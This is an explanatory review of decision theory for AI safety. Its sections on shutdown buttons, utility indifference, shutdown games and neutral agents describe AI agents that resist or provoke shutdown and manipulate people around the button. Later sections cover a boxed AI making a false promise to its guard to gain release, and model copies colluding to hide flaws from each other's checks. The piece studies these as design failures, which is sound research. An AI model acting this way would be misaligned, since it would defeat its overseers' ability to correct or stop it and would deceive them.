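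An agent in this framework conditions on its own actions, but this need not bring back the self-delusion of the prize game, which came from using somebody else's actions as a guide to one's own. An agent that knows it opens boxes without knowing where the prize is finds no correlation between its choice and the prize, so conditioning gives the correct 50%. Retraining on the agent's own actions works for the same reason. Treating every action as an intervention also gives 50%, but it ignores real correlations as well, so the agent would defect against an identical copy. The prize game therefore shows that a conditioning agent needs an accurate model of itself, but it doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning. Even with an accurate self-model, an evidential agent would still pay the researcher who writes letters about scandals.

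### Planning for the worst case

Real agents are unlikely to have a grain of truth, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous collaborator introduced in 2020, is meant for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind.

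The agent uses probabilities for ordinary uncertainty and a set of evaluators for Knightian uncertainty, where it has no good basis for assigning probabilities. Each evaluator has a probability distribution over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and a policy's value under that evaluator is λ × (expected reward) + b. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the evaluators is highest. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to b the reward the policy would have received in them. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, much as updateless decision theory does.

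One experiment used two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, from 30% to 70% for arm 1 and from 40% to 80% for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if arm 1 kept paying more, because an adversary might be waiting for it to switch before lowering arm 1's chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2.

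In a second experiment, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that started with different estimates of how common risky worlds were. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy for its world.

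| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects an agent that would otherwise act on a badly mistaken prior, but it reduces reward in safe worlds. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The benefit of caution also depends on how mistaken the prior is. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid the trapped arm if it thought there was more than a 4% chance that the world was risky. A moderately cautious prior would therefore have given much the same protection.

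Aryal and colleagues also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts "one box" with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's expected payoff in dollars is 10q + (1 − p), where p is the probability that it takes only one box and q is the probability that this box contains $10. The payoff rises with p whenever the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, for example, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. On average over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it, as it should.

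Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses correctly for the right reason, whereas an evidential agent takes one box without understanding the causal structure. The scores are not evidence for this, because both agents would earn the same. Their agent also had nothing to learn, since the researchers gave it all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the forecast depends on its policy. It had no Knightian uncertainty either, so its worst-case reasoning had no effect, and any agent that compared policies using the same formula would have done as well.

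Learning this from experience is harder. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that, in problems like Newcomb's, agents that learn a value for each action from the rewards they receive can settle only on policies that pass the causal theorists' test of ratifiability. If such agents settle on a policy in Newcomb's problem itself, they take both boxes.

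## A shutdown button whose effect depends on how the agent conditions

A designer who is unsure of an AI system's goal or its outcome model will want a way to switch it off. Adding a shutdown button may not be enough, because a system with almost any goal expects to achieve less of it once it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong instead proposed making the AI indifferent to being stopped.

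*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a formal problem. It calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent with a shutdown button shuts down after a press, does not prevent or cause a press, ensures that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In the paper's model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again.

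The obvious design gives the agent two utility functions. U_normal applies while the button is unpressed, and U_shutdown, which rewards shutting down, applies after a press. If the agent expects less utility after a press than without one, it will give up some utility to prevent the press, and if it expects more, it will give up some to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) uses this second tendency. It proposes systems whose goal is to be shut down, so that one that escaped control would switch itself off instead of harming people. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

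Setting the two values equal at the start does not keep them equal as the agent's circumstances change. An agent that later won a lottery would have more to lose from a button press and would start to resist it, while one that suffered a loss would start to seek it. Utility indifference therefore adds a correction that changes with those circumstances.

### Three ways to calculate the correction

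For each action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_normal | unpressed, a] − E[U_shutdown | pressed, a],

and an agent whose button has been pressed receives U_shutdown + f(a). The first term compensates it for the normal utility it would otherwise have expected, and the second cancels whatever it expects from shutdown. The two cases then have the same expected value, so the agent should have no reason to prefer either.

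Suppose an agent has a task that succeeds with probability 0.6, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The outcome is settled before the button can be pressed, and shutdown utility is always 1 after a press. Under action A, a fair coin flip determines whether the button is pressed. Under action B, the agent builds a device that presses the button exactly when the task fails.

Under action A, the coin reveals nothing about the task, so the correction is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4:

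A: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6.

Under action B, an unpressed button means that the task has succeeded. Expected normal utility given an unpressed button is therefore 1, and the correction is 1 − 1 = 0:

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0) = 1.

The agent would give up almost 0.4 units of utility to build the device, although the device doesn't help with the task. This is managing the news, within a mechanism meant to make the agent safe.

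The correction can use intervention on the button instead. Setting the button to "unpressed" cuts the arrow from the task's failure to the button, so the chance of success stays at 0.6 under either action, and the correction is −0.4 for both. If the agent still takes the expectation of its utility in the ordinary way, action B comes to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.84.

B is still better than A, because a failure that would have paid nothing now pays 0.6 once the device has pressed the button. The advantage disappears only if the agent also uses intervention to evaluate the two cases themselves:

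B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6.

| Calculation | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning in every term | 0.6 | 1 |
| Intervention in the correction only | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Intervention in every term | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The goal, the button and the probabilities are the same in every row. But the last row is not the ordinary expectation of a utility function, because the agent deliberately ignores the link between failure and the button. A designer therefore cannot get this result by rewriting the goal without also changing how the agent evaluates it.

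### What Soares and colleagues proved

Soares and colleagues analysed the version that uses conditioning throughout. They proved that the agent shuts down after a press, because the correction depends only on its first action and so can't affect its choice between shutting down and carrying on. They also proved that it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal just to change the probability of a press. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly like an agent with the normal goal that believes nobody will press the button.

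This belief causes trouble when the press is correlated with something the agent cares about. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because if the button is unpressed, the coin must have landed heads. The same reasoning would lead the agent to take wild gambles and arrange for a press whenever it lost. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that somebody else would press it.

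The agent may also want to stop the programmers from pressing the button in response to good news. If the programmers in the earlier example were going to press the button exactly when the task succeeded, an unpressed button would mean failure, and the agent would value its prospects at 0. It would then have a reason to change the programmers' minds, even though the correction was supposed to remove every reason to interfere with them.

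Soares and colleagues noticed the resemblance to evidential decision theory and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, but they left investigating this to future work. *Corrigibility* therefore contains no result about a causal version.

They considered another failure harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but it won't spend any time or computing power on this if doing so interferes with its normal goal at all. To put numbers on it, let action C be like action A, except that the agent saves time by not connecting the machines. The task now succeeds with probability 0.61, but after a press the machines keep running, and shutdown utility is −1,000. The correction is 0.61 + 1,000, so a press is worth

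−1,000 + 0.61 + 1,000 = 0.61.

C is therefore worth 0.61, and the agent prefers it to A. The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage, however large it is.

Intervention does not change this result. When every term uses it, the value of an action a is

P(unpressed | a) × E[U_normal | do(unpressed), a] + P(pressed | a) × (E[U_shutdown | do(pressed), a] + f(a)).

Since f(a) now subtracts the same shutdown term, the expression reduces to E[U_normal | do(unpressed), a]. Shutdown utility therefore has no effect on the agent's first action. The agent no longer builds devices to press the button after bad news, but it is still indifferent to whether the button will stop its machines.

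The later paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) also found, for a related design, that small differences in expected reward decide how the agent treats its button. In this design, an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would otherwise have expected from the moment it reached the button. It allows itself to be shut down if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward. But if the button's parts would be slightly useful elsewhere, it has a reason to take the button apart.

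### Fixed points that are missing or odd

MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an edited talk by Yudkowsky, describes three attempts to build such a button for a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The first switches between the two utility functions, so the robot tries either to stop the programmers from pressing the button or to trick them into pressing it. The second adds a correction equal to the best normal utility the robot can expect minus the best shutdown utility. This robot acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Disconnecting the button lowers the best available shutdown utility but raises the correction by the same amount, so the robot has no reason to keep it connected.

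The third attempt drops the correction and looks for a policy that is consistent with its own effect on the button. Let q be the probability of a press if the agent follows a policy π₀. The agent treats q as fixed and gives every policy π the value

(1 − q) × E[U_normal | unpressed, π] + q × E[U_shutdown | pressed, π].

It may adopt π₀ only if π₀ itself has the highest value. Such a policy is called a fixed point, and often there isn't one.

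Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which credits this idea to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, gives an example in which an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth and both utility functions value the Earth's survival. Suppose the agent starts with q = 10%. If it plans to press the button exactly when the asteroid strikes, its formula gives a strike a weight of only 10%, so the plan looks excellent. But this plan makes a press 99% likely, which raises q to 99%. The agent now does better by planning to press the button exactly when the asteroid misses, which gives a strike a weight of only 1%. That plan makes a press only 1% likely, so the first plan looks best again, and the agent never settles on a plan.

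A fixed point can also be bad. In the task example, the device that presses the button after a failure produces a press with probability 0.4. When q = 0.4, action B is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the highest value possible, so the agent can consistently choose it.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces conditioning on the button with intervening on it. The agent then has no reason to link the button to the asteroid, because setting the button doesn't change the asteroid's course. According to MIRI, this version does have fixed points, but they are "odd". According to Arbital, the agent might misbehave because it gives little or no probability to the actual world, in which the button is correlated with other things.

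### Preparing for a press that nobody makes

The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes this suspicion more precise by replacing the abstract intervention with two rare accidents. With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down even if people push it. With the same probability, another mechanism pushes the button down by itself. The agent receives normal utility in the first case and shutdown utility in the second. In all other cases, its actions don't affect its utility.

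This design has no correction term, so shutdown utility doesn't cancel out. If both accidents have equal weight, actions A and B are each worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 before multiplying by the tiny probability. Action C, which leaves the machines unconnected, is worth 0.61 − 1,000. The agent therefore connects them, and it has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

However, the agent now plans as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether anyone pushes it. This makes it accept bad bets. Suppose a gambler offers the agent $1 if somebody pushes the button and it stays up, in return for $1,000 if somebody pushes it and it goes down. If money matters only to the agent's normal goal, it accepts, because it values money only when the button stays up. But the button nearly always works, so the agent nearly always loses $1,000 when somebody pushes it.

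The second problem, which the post credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If people push the button and it fails, they may try to destroy the system with bombs. The agent values its normal goal only when the button fails by accident, so it has a strong reason to prepare for such an attack, for example by manipulating people psychologically so that they don't resist.

The agent also has no reason to keep the button within anyone's reach, because pushing it makes no difference in either accident. It prepares its machines to stop when the button is down, but it would pour a floor over the button if that saved a little concrete.

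*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a similar rule called causal indifference, which intervenes on the person's request to shut down instead of on the button. The agent must then be ready to receive and carry out a request, and it has no reason to build machines that would ignore one. But the request depends on what the person knows, and the intervention cuts that link. Carey and Everitt point out that the agent therefore has no incentive to inform her properly. She might never ask for a shutdown because she doesn't know what the system is doing.

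### A person's wish as the starting point

*Stop button* proposes intervening earlier still, on whether people want to press the button. The agent considers one case in which they want to stop it and another in which they don't. It assumes that nothing else in the world can influence which case holds, so it sees nothing to gain from manipulating people's wishes. In the first case it wants the button to be pressed, and in the second it pursues its normal goal. The agent now has a reason not to cover the button with concrete, because that would prevent people who want to press it from doing so.

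According to the post, the solution is imperfect. The AI needs a causal model, roughly a program that simulates the world, and somebody must identify the part of it that represents a person's wish to press the button. In real life, people often want to press the button because the system did something alarming. An agent that ignores this connection has the same kind of mistaken belief that led to the bad bets. The goal in the stopping case also needs more detail, because an agent that only wants the button to be pressed has no reason to avoid leaving behind another agent that continues its work.

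This proposal depends completely on the choice of outcome model. If the agent conditioned on people's wishes instead of intervening on them, it could use a variant of the device from the task example. It could arrange to alarm people exactly when its task failed, and then treat their calm as evidence of success.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the mistaken beliefs that come with an intervention. *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* notes that defining indifference in terms of which utility function people choose allows "infinite improbability drives", in which the agent acts as if it could make unlikely events happen. Its method avoids this problem by replacing exact indifference with some inclination not to interfere in human choices.

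### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt ask how a system would have to behave for a person to be safe, whatever goal produced that behaviour. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for utility. Their shutdown diagram has nodes for the agent's first decision, the person's request, the agent's second decision, whether the system shuts down, and the person's utility. The system counts as shut down only if any other agents it has built are shut down too. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls these diagrams shutdown games.

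Three conditions together guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level. The system must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down if she asks. She must be vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever stopping would be better for her than continuing, given what she knows. The system must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would give her an expected utility of at least 0. Obedience and vigilance ensure that the system continues only when, given what she knows, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always stopped, which caution ensures is at least 0.

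Caution prevents a system from making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare turn it off. But the conditions still permit some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall.

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot to distinguish control from good results. One version manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but it has worked out her values and stops whenever she would be better off without it. If she came to want only to be obeyed, this chatbot would leave her with a utility of −1, while a system that shut down would leave her with 0.

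The guarantee does not require the system itself to follow CDT, because it concerns behaviour. But the definition of obedience uses an intervention:

P(system shuts down | do(request)) = 1.

A weaker definition requires only that the system never keeps running after someone actually asks it to shut down. A system could satisfy this definition by ensuring that nobody ever asked. The intervention tests what the system would do if a request came anyway. The outcome model is therefore now part of the designer's test instead of the agent's calculation, although an agent that tries to satisfy the conditions must still predict the effects of such an intervention.

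Carey and Everitt also propose a procedure that picks the best policy among those that meet all three conditions. It works if any such policy exists, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could specify that function would have little need for a shutdown button. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or favouring actions with small or reversible effects, but it is an open question whether these are close enough.

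### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest why the button is so hard to build. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they have to give up something else they value to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much one of these theorems shows about catastrophes. The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the results of tampering with its button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human preferences would care whether it was disobeying a request to stop. The request would also be evidence that carrying on was dangerous, so even an agent that cared only about results might prefer to stop.

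In this second reply, the agent conditions on somebody else's action, which evidential and causal theorists both accept. One weakness, which Carey and Everitt describe, is that an agent trying to infer what people want may ignore their instructions if it thinks they make mistakes or if its initial beliefs about their values are wrong.

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between a longer life and a shorter one, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything for more time. Improving the longer life does not make the agent prefer it, as it would if the two lives had equal utility.

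Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained reinforcement-learning agents on this principle in 2026. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could step on a button to delay the end of the game. The training reward discouraged them from repeatedly choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to choose between the available lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

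Thorstad objects that this makes agents waste opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares an agent only with the best result for the length it played. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off not having paid. The tax dodger ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, much as the neutral agent ignores how its choices affect how long it will run. The neutral agent does this deliberately, and whether the lost opportunities are justified depends on how likely an ordinary agent would be to resist shutdown.

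An agent with no preference for a longer life still needs a way to predict what happens in a life of a given length. Suppose it gives the unpressed case a fixed weight of 80% and the pressed case 20%, and values the task's success equally in both. If it conditions on the button, the device that presses it after a failure is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the coin. With equal weights, the device is worth only 0.5. If the agent intervenes on the button instead, both actions are worth 0.6 for any weights. An agent that conditions on the button could therefore have its own button pressed after a failure, even with no wish to live longer, because this makes an unpressed button evidence of success.

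## Whether designers need the theory before they build

A developer could test for a fault like this by running the system through thousands of simulated tasks and retraining it whenever it built a device that presses the button after a failure. Soares and Fallenstein argue that tests alone cannot justify much confidence in a very capable system. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated circuit board would not have revealed this, because the simulation would have contained no nearby computers.

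Besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this system would solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start now. They compare this work to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw the tree of all possible games and work backwards from the endings. No computer can draw the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can say what her shortcuts are approximating. Decision theory has no equivalent of the tree, because it still lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals.

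Defenders of this research want to understand reasoning well enough to predict which designs will work and to trace a fault to its cause. They don't propose to install a decision theory in a machine. Evolution produced brains that cope with uncertainty without using any theory of probability, and a developer might build a good decision-maker by trial and error, but she would struggle to predict what it would do in a new situation. Soares and Fallenstein accept that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. They claim only that some of the theory should come first when mistakes can kill people.

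### Whether the theory would fit a trained system

Developers now train large networks on data and feedback, and nobody writes down the resulting decision procedure. Sceptics doubt that a theory of ideal reasoning would describe such a network closely enough to be useful. Updateless decision theory, for example, does little to explain why AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, chose one move over another. Defenders answer that probability theory, expected utility and game theory helped researchers build such programs. But those theories were already well developed when engineers used them, while the theory of logical counterfactuals is still poorly developed.

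Even a finished theory might be a poor guide for a real machine. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant suggests that an ideal reasoner should follow an updateless form of EDT, but adds that a real agent that naively pretended to be ideal could cause a catastrophe. The tickle defence protects an ideal reasoner, but a real program may lack the self-knowledge that the defence requires. Demski expects better concepts to remove this paradox, but he also asks whether realistic agents have a prior, which an updateless agent needs to choose its policy, or only a series of partly consistent beliefs.

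Sceptics also suggest that developers could train a system to reason in ways that people approve of, and to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the possible harm is large. The system would need only a rough understanding of human values to know that people don't want to be killed. If a lack of theory causes trouble, sceptics expect some of it to appear in weaker systems, where developers can study it safely. This is the strongest argument against making decision theory a priority, but some of the failures described in earlier sections would give little warning. Retro blackmail, for instance, causes no trouble until an adversary has the system's original code.

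Writers also disagree about how often such adversaries appear. Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they will decide. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold in an interview has a confident manner, and the interviewer responds to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* answers that resolving to be bold causes the confident manner, so a causal reasoner would also resolve to be bold. A candidate who arrives shy can't undo the first impression by acting boldly later.

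That answer seems right for job interviews, but programs differ from candidates. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, agrees that the theories probably give the same advice in most situations, but points out that successful software normally runs as many copies. Programmers fix in advance how today's copies deal with one another, while future copies will make more of their own decisions.

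### Leaving the problem to the machines

A sceptic can accept that the theory matters and still argue that designers can postpone it. The first very powerful AI systems may be only somewhat more capable than people, and ordinary training may be enough to make them safe. Those systems could then finish the theory before anyone built something stronger.

Soares and Fallenstein reply that a system won't necessarily correct its own outcome model, since an agent using causal decision theory would pay to keep its flaw in the retro blackmail problem. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because a developer could ask one system for a theory and use that theory to build another system. They also argue that some tasks are safer to delegate than others. A machine with poor vision could still do good research on computer vision, and it would have a reason to improve its own. By contrast, before anyone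 understood probability, it would have been much harder to ask a machine for "good ways to revise how confident you are", because nobody could have said what counted as a good answer.

Soares and Fallenstein don't rule out delegation. A system might work out which decision theory people would have chosen if they had had more time to think. But its developers would have to trust its judgement, and it would need some decision theory to use in the meantime. They note that even CDT is not ready for this role. Somebody would have to specify which part of the machine counts as its action, and the machine might overheat if it chose an option that took a lot of computing.

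Much of the remaining work is mathematical, and machines can help with it safely because a computer can check their proofs. A proof can show that a certain kind of agent turns down the extra $1,000 even when it can see the million in the other box, but people would still have to judge whether the agent is right to do so, and they don't agree even about Newcomb's problem. Delegating work to machines therefore looks most promising for finding the consequences of theories and contradictions in them, and least promising for choosing between theories whose consequences are already known.

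### A correct outcome model with a bad goal

Soares and Fallenstein think that AI systems could become smarter than people without a correct decision theory, using flawed methods such as Pearl's. A better outcome model would mainly change how a system used its abilities, and whether that helped anyone would depend on the system's goal.

An FDT agent cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because cooperating earns it more, so its cooperation is not evidence of kindness. It defects against a machine that always cooperates, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if whoever filled them made no prediction.

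This matters for the hope that a powerful AI would share its gains with people in return for its freedom. Suppose a system that cares only about money asks its guard to release it and promises people half of all it earns. The guard can't read its code, but she thinks there is an even chance that it will keep its word, so she releases it. She would have done so whatever the system was going to do, so an FDT agent would break the promise, because keeping it would cost half its earnings and gain it nothing.

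It would keep its word only if the guard's decision depended closely enough on what it would later do. Suppose she forecasts its conduct correctly with probability r and releases it only if she forecasts that it will pay. As a share of the possible earnings, the two policies are worth

keep the promise: r × 0.5

break the promise: (1 − r) × 1.

Keeping the promise is better only if r is above two thirds. The system also has a reason to make itself look honest, which would make a false promise harder to detect. A guard who could understand its code well enough to prevent this might do better to build a system with no motive to cheat her.

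A correct outcome model would also remove weaknesses that people could use against a system with the wrong goals. An updateless agent that ignores blackmail might also ignore its developers' threats. Soares and Fallenstein say they limit their agenda to tools for designing aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. Protection against exploitation does not clearly meet this standard, because it helps an agent with almost any goal.

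### When it protects people anyway

The protection helps people when the system is working for them. If a pension fund's AI reasons by conditioning, it responds to a letter about a scandal by paying $100 million of the pensioners' money to someone who makes a living from such letters.

People could also suffer in a commitment race between AI systems, even if each system served its owners faithfully. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The agenda studies changes to how agents bargain that would leave all of them better off.

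Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure with a similar aim. Each party starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of outcomes that are each slightly worse for its opponent and worse still for itself. The payoffs might start at 100 for each party, then fall to 98 for the one making the offer and 99 for its opponent, then to 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the parties meet at an outcome that wastes a little value but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand.

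*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* objects that a party may refuse to take part. If it expects its opponent to back down anyway, it won't want a procedure that makes disagreement less damaging, because its opponent might then demand more. Teaching both systems the same decision theory would not remove the problem either. They could still start with different beliefs or describe the situation differently, and then a system could infer little about the other's choice from its own.

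Some safeguards depend directly on the outcome model. One is the shutdown correction that conditions on the button, and another is using one copy of a model to check another copy's plans. Suppose each copy wants its own flawed plans to pass but earns a reward for reporting flaws in the other's. If the payoffs match the Prisoner's Dilemma, reporting corresponds to defecting. Causal agents would report each other, while EDT and FDT agents would keep quiet. Causal reasoning would therefore protect the developer in this case, even though it leaves each agent a point worse off in the original game.

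A designer might therefore want an AI to use a decision theory that she would reject for herself. Garrabrant mentions that one might prefer tools that do not identify with their algorithm, and Oesterheld likewise separates which theory is right from which one an AI should follow. For a system that checks copies of itself, the safer theory may be the one that does worse in the game between copies.

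### How training shapes an outcome model

Designers can choose an AI's decision theory only if they know how training produces one. Oesterheld uses a simple model of reinforcement learning in which an agent tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. The overseer scores each action by how good she expects the resulting state of the world to be. She can calculate that expectation by conditioning on the action or by intervening on it. The agent can predict its score in either way too, so the overseer and the agent may use different decision theories.

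Whether the overseer's decision theory or the agent's own governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards, she can score the agent without using her theory, so the agent's theory determines what it does. If she sees only which boxes the agent took, she has to estimate the payoff, and her theory determines what the agent does. If she conditions on the agent's choice, she would score taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so even a causal agent would take one box to get the higher score.

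| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer counts the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Takes both | Takes both |
| CDT | EDT | Takes both | Takes one |
| EDT | CDT | Takes one | Takes both |
| EDT | EDT | Takes one | Takes one |

Suppose a causal overseer sees the agent's choice but not the contents of the opaque box, which she initially thought had an even chance of being full. If the agent takes both boxes, she concludes that it probably has little money, and her honest estimate is $101,000. But reporting honest estimates would teach the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to use her initial odds, scoring that choice at $501,000 and taking one box at $500,000. People who train an AI by approving or rejecting its actions also have to choose between these two ways of scoring, whether or not they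 have heard of decision theory.

Oesterheld's model covers a single decision by an agent that has already learned how its world works, and he left open which theory describes existing learning algorithms. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues address part of that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They observe that reinforcement learning researchers had largely ignored Newcomblike problems. They also find that some agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, which suggests that learning from rewards often favours causal behaviour.

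Demski argues in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that what an agent learns to do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does. If the predictor does, an evidential agent learns to take one box. A causal agent that learns about causes by experiment might do the same, since no experiment would show that its choice doesn't fill the box. If the agent knows its own choice at least as well as the predictor does, the forecast adds nothing to what the agent knows about its choice, and both kinds of agent learn to take both boxes.

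### Training a model against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) shows how a scoring rule can teach causal reasoning to a language model. In the experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 stories in which it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. In one story, the two players run market stalls that sell the same goods, and each must decide whether to hold its price or slash it. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

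The model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points that its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Their grades are

cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training favours defection. With these payoffs, the average always equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls to 0 as the model learns to defect. If all had cooperated, each answer would have earned 1. The rule evaluates each answer while holding the other 15 fixed, just as a causal agent holds its copy's choice fixed. A rule that compared whole groups would have rewarded cooperation.

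The training also changed the model's answers to abstract questions. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The number of times it agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational rose from 0 in 20 attempts before training to 18 afterwards.

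But the change depended on how the question was worded. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT and FDT first appeared, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. The trained model answered "no" all 20 times, and its reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with the forum's users. It seems to have learned a tendency to favour causal arguments, which other associations can outweigh, rather than a single new outcome model.

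The researchers caution that developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker in more varied training, and later training might reverse it. Still, a short course of training on games about prices changed this model's opinion about which decision theory is correct. Its opinion is therefore weak evidence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to ask an AI which theory is right.

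This kind of training may also change a model's goals. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for the points it scored itself in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one where a player decides how to divide a sum of money. A developer who sees a system start to defect therefore can't tell from that alone whether its outcome model or its goal has changed.

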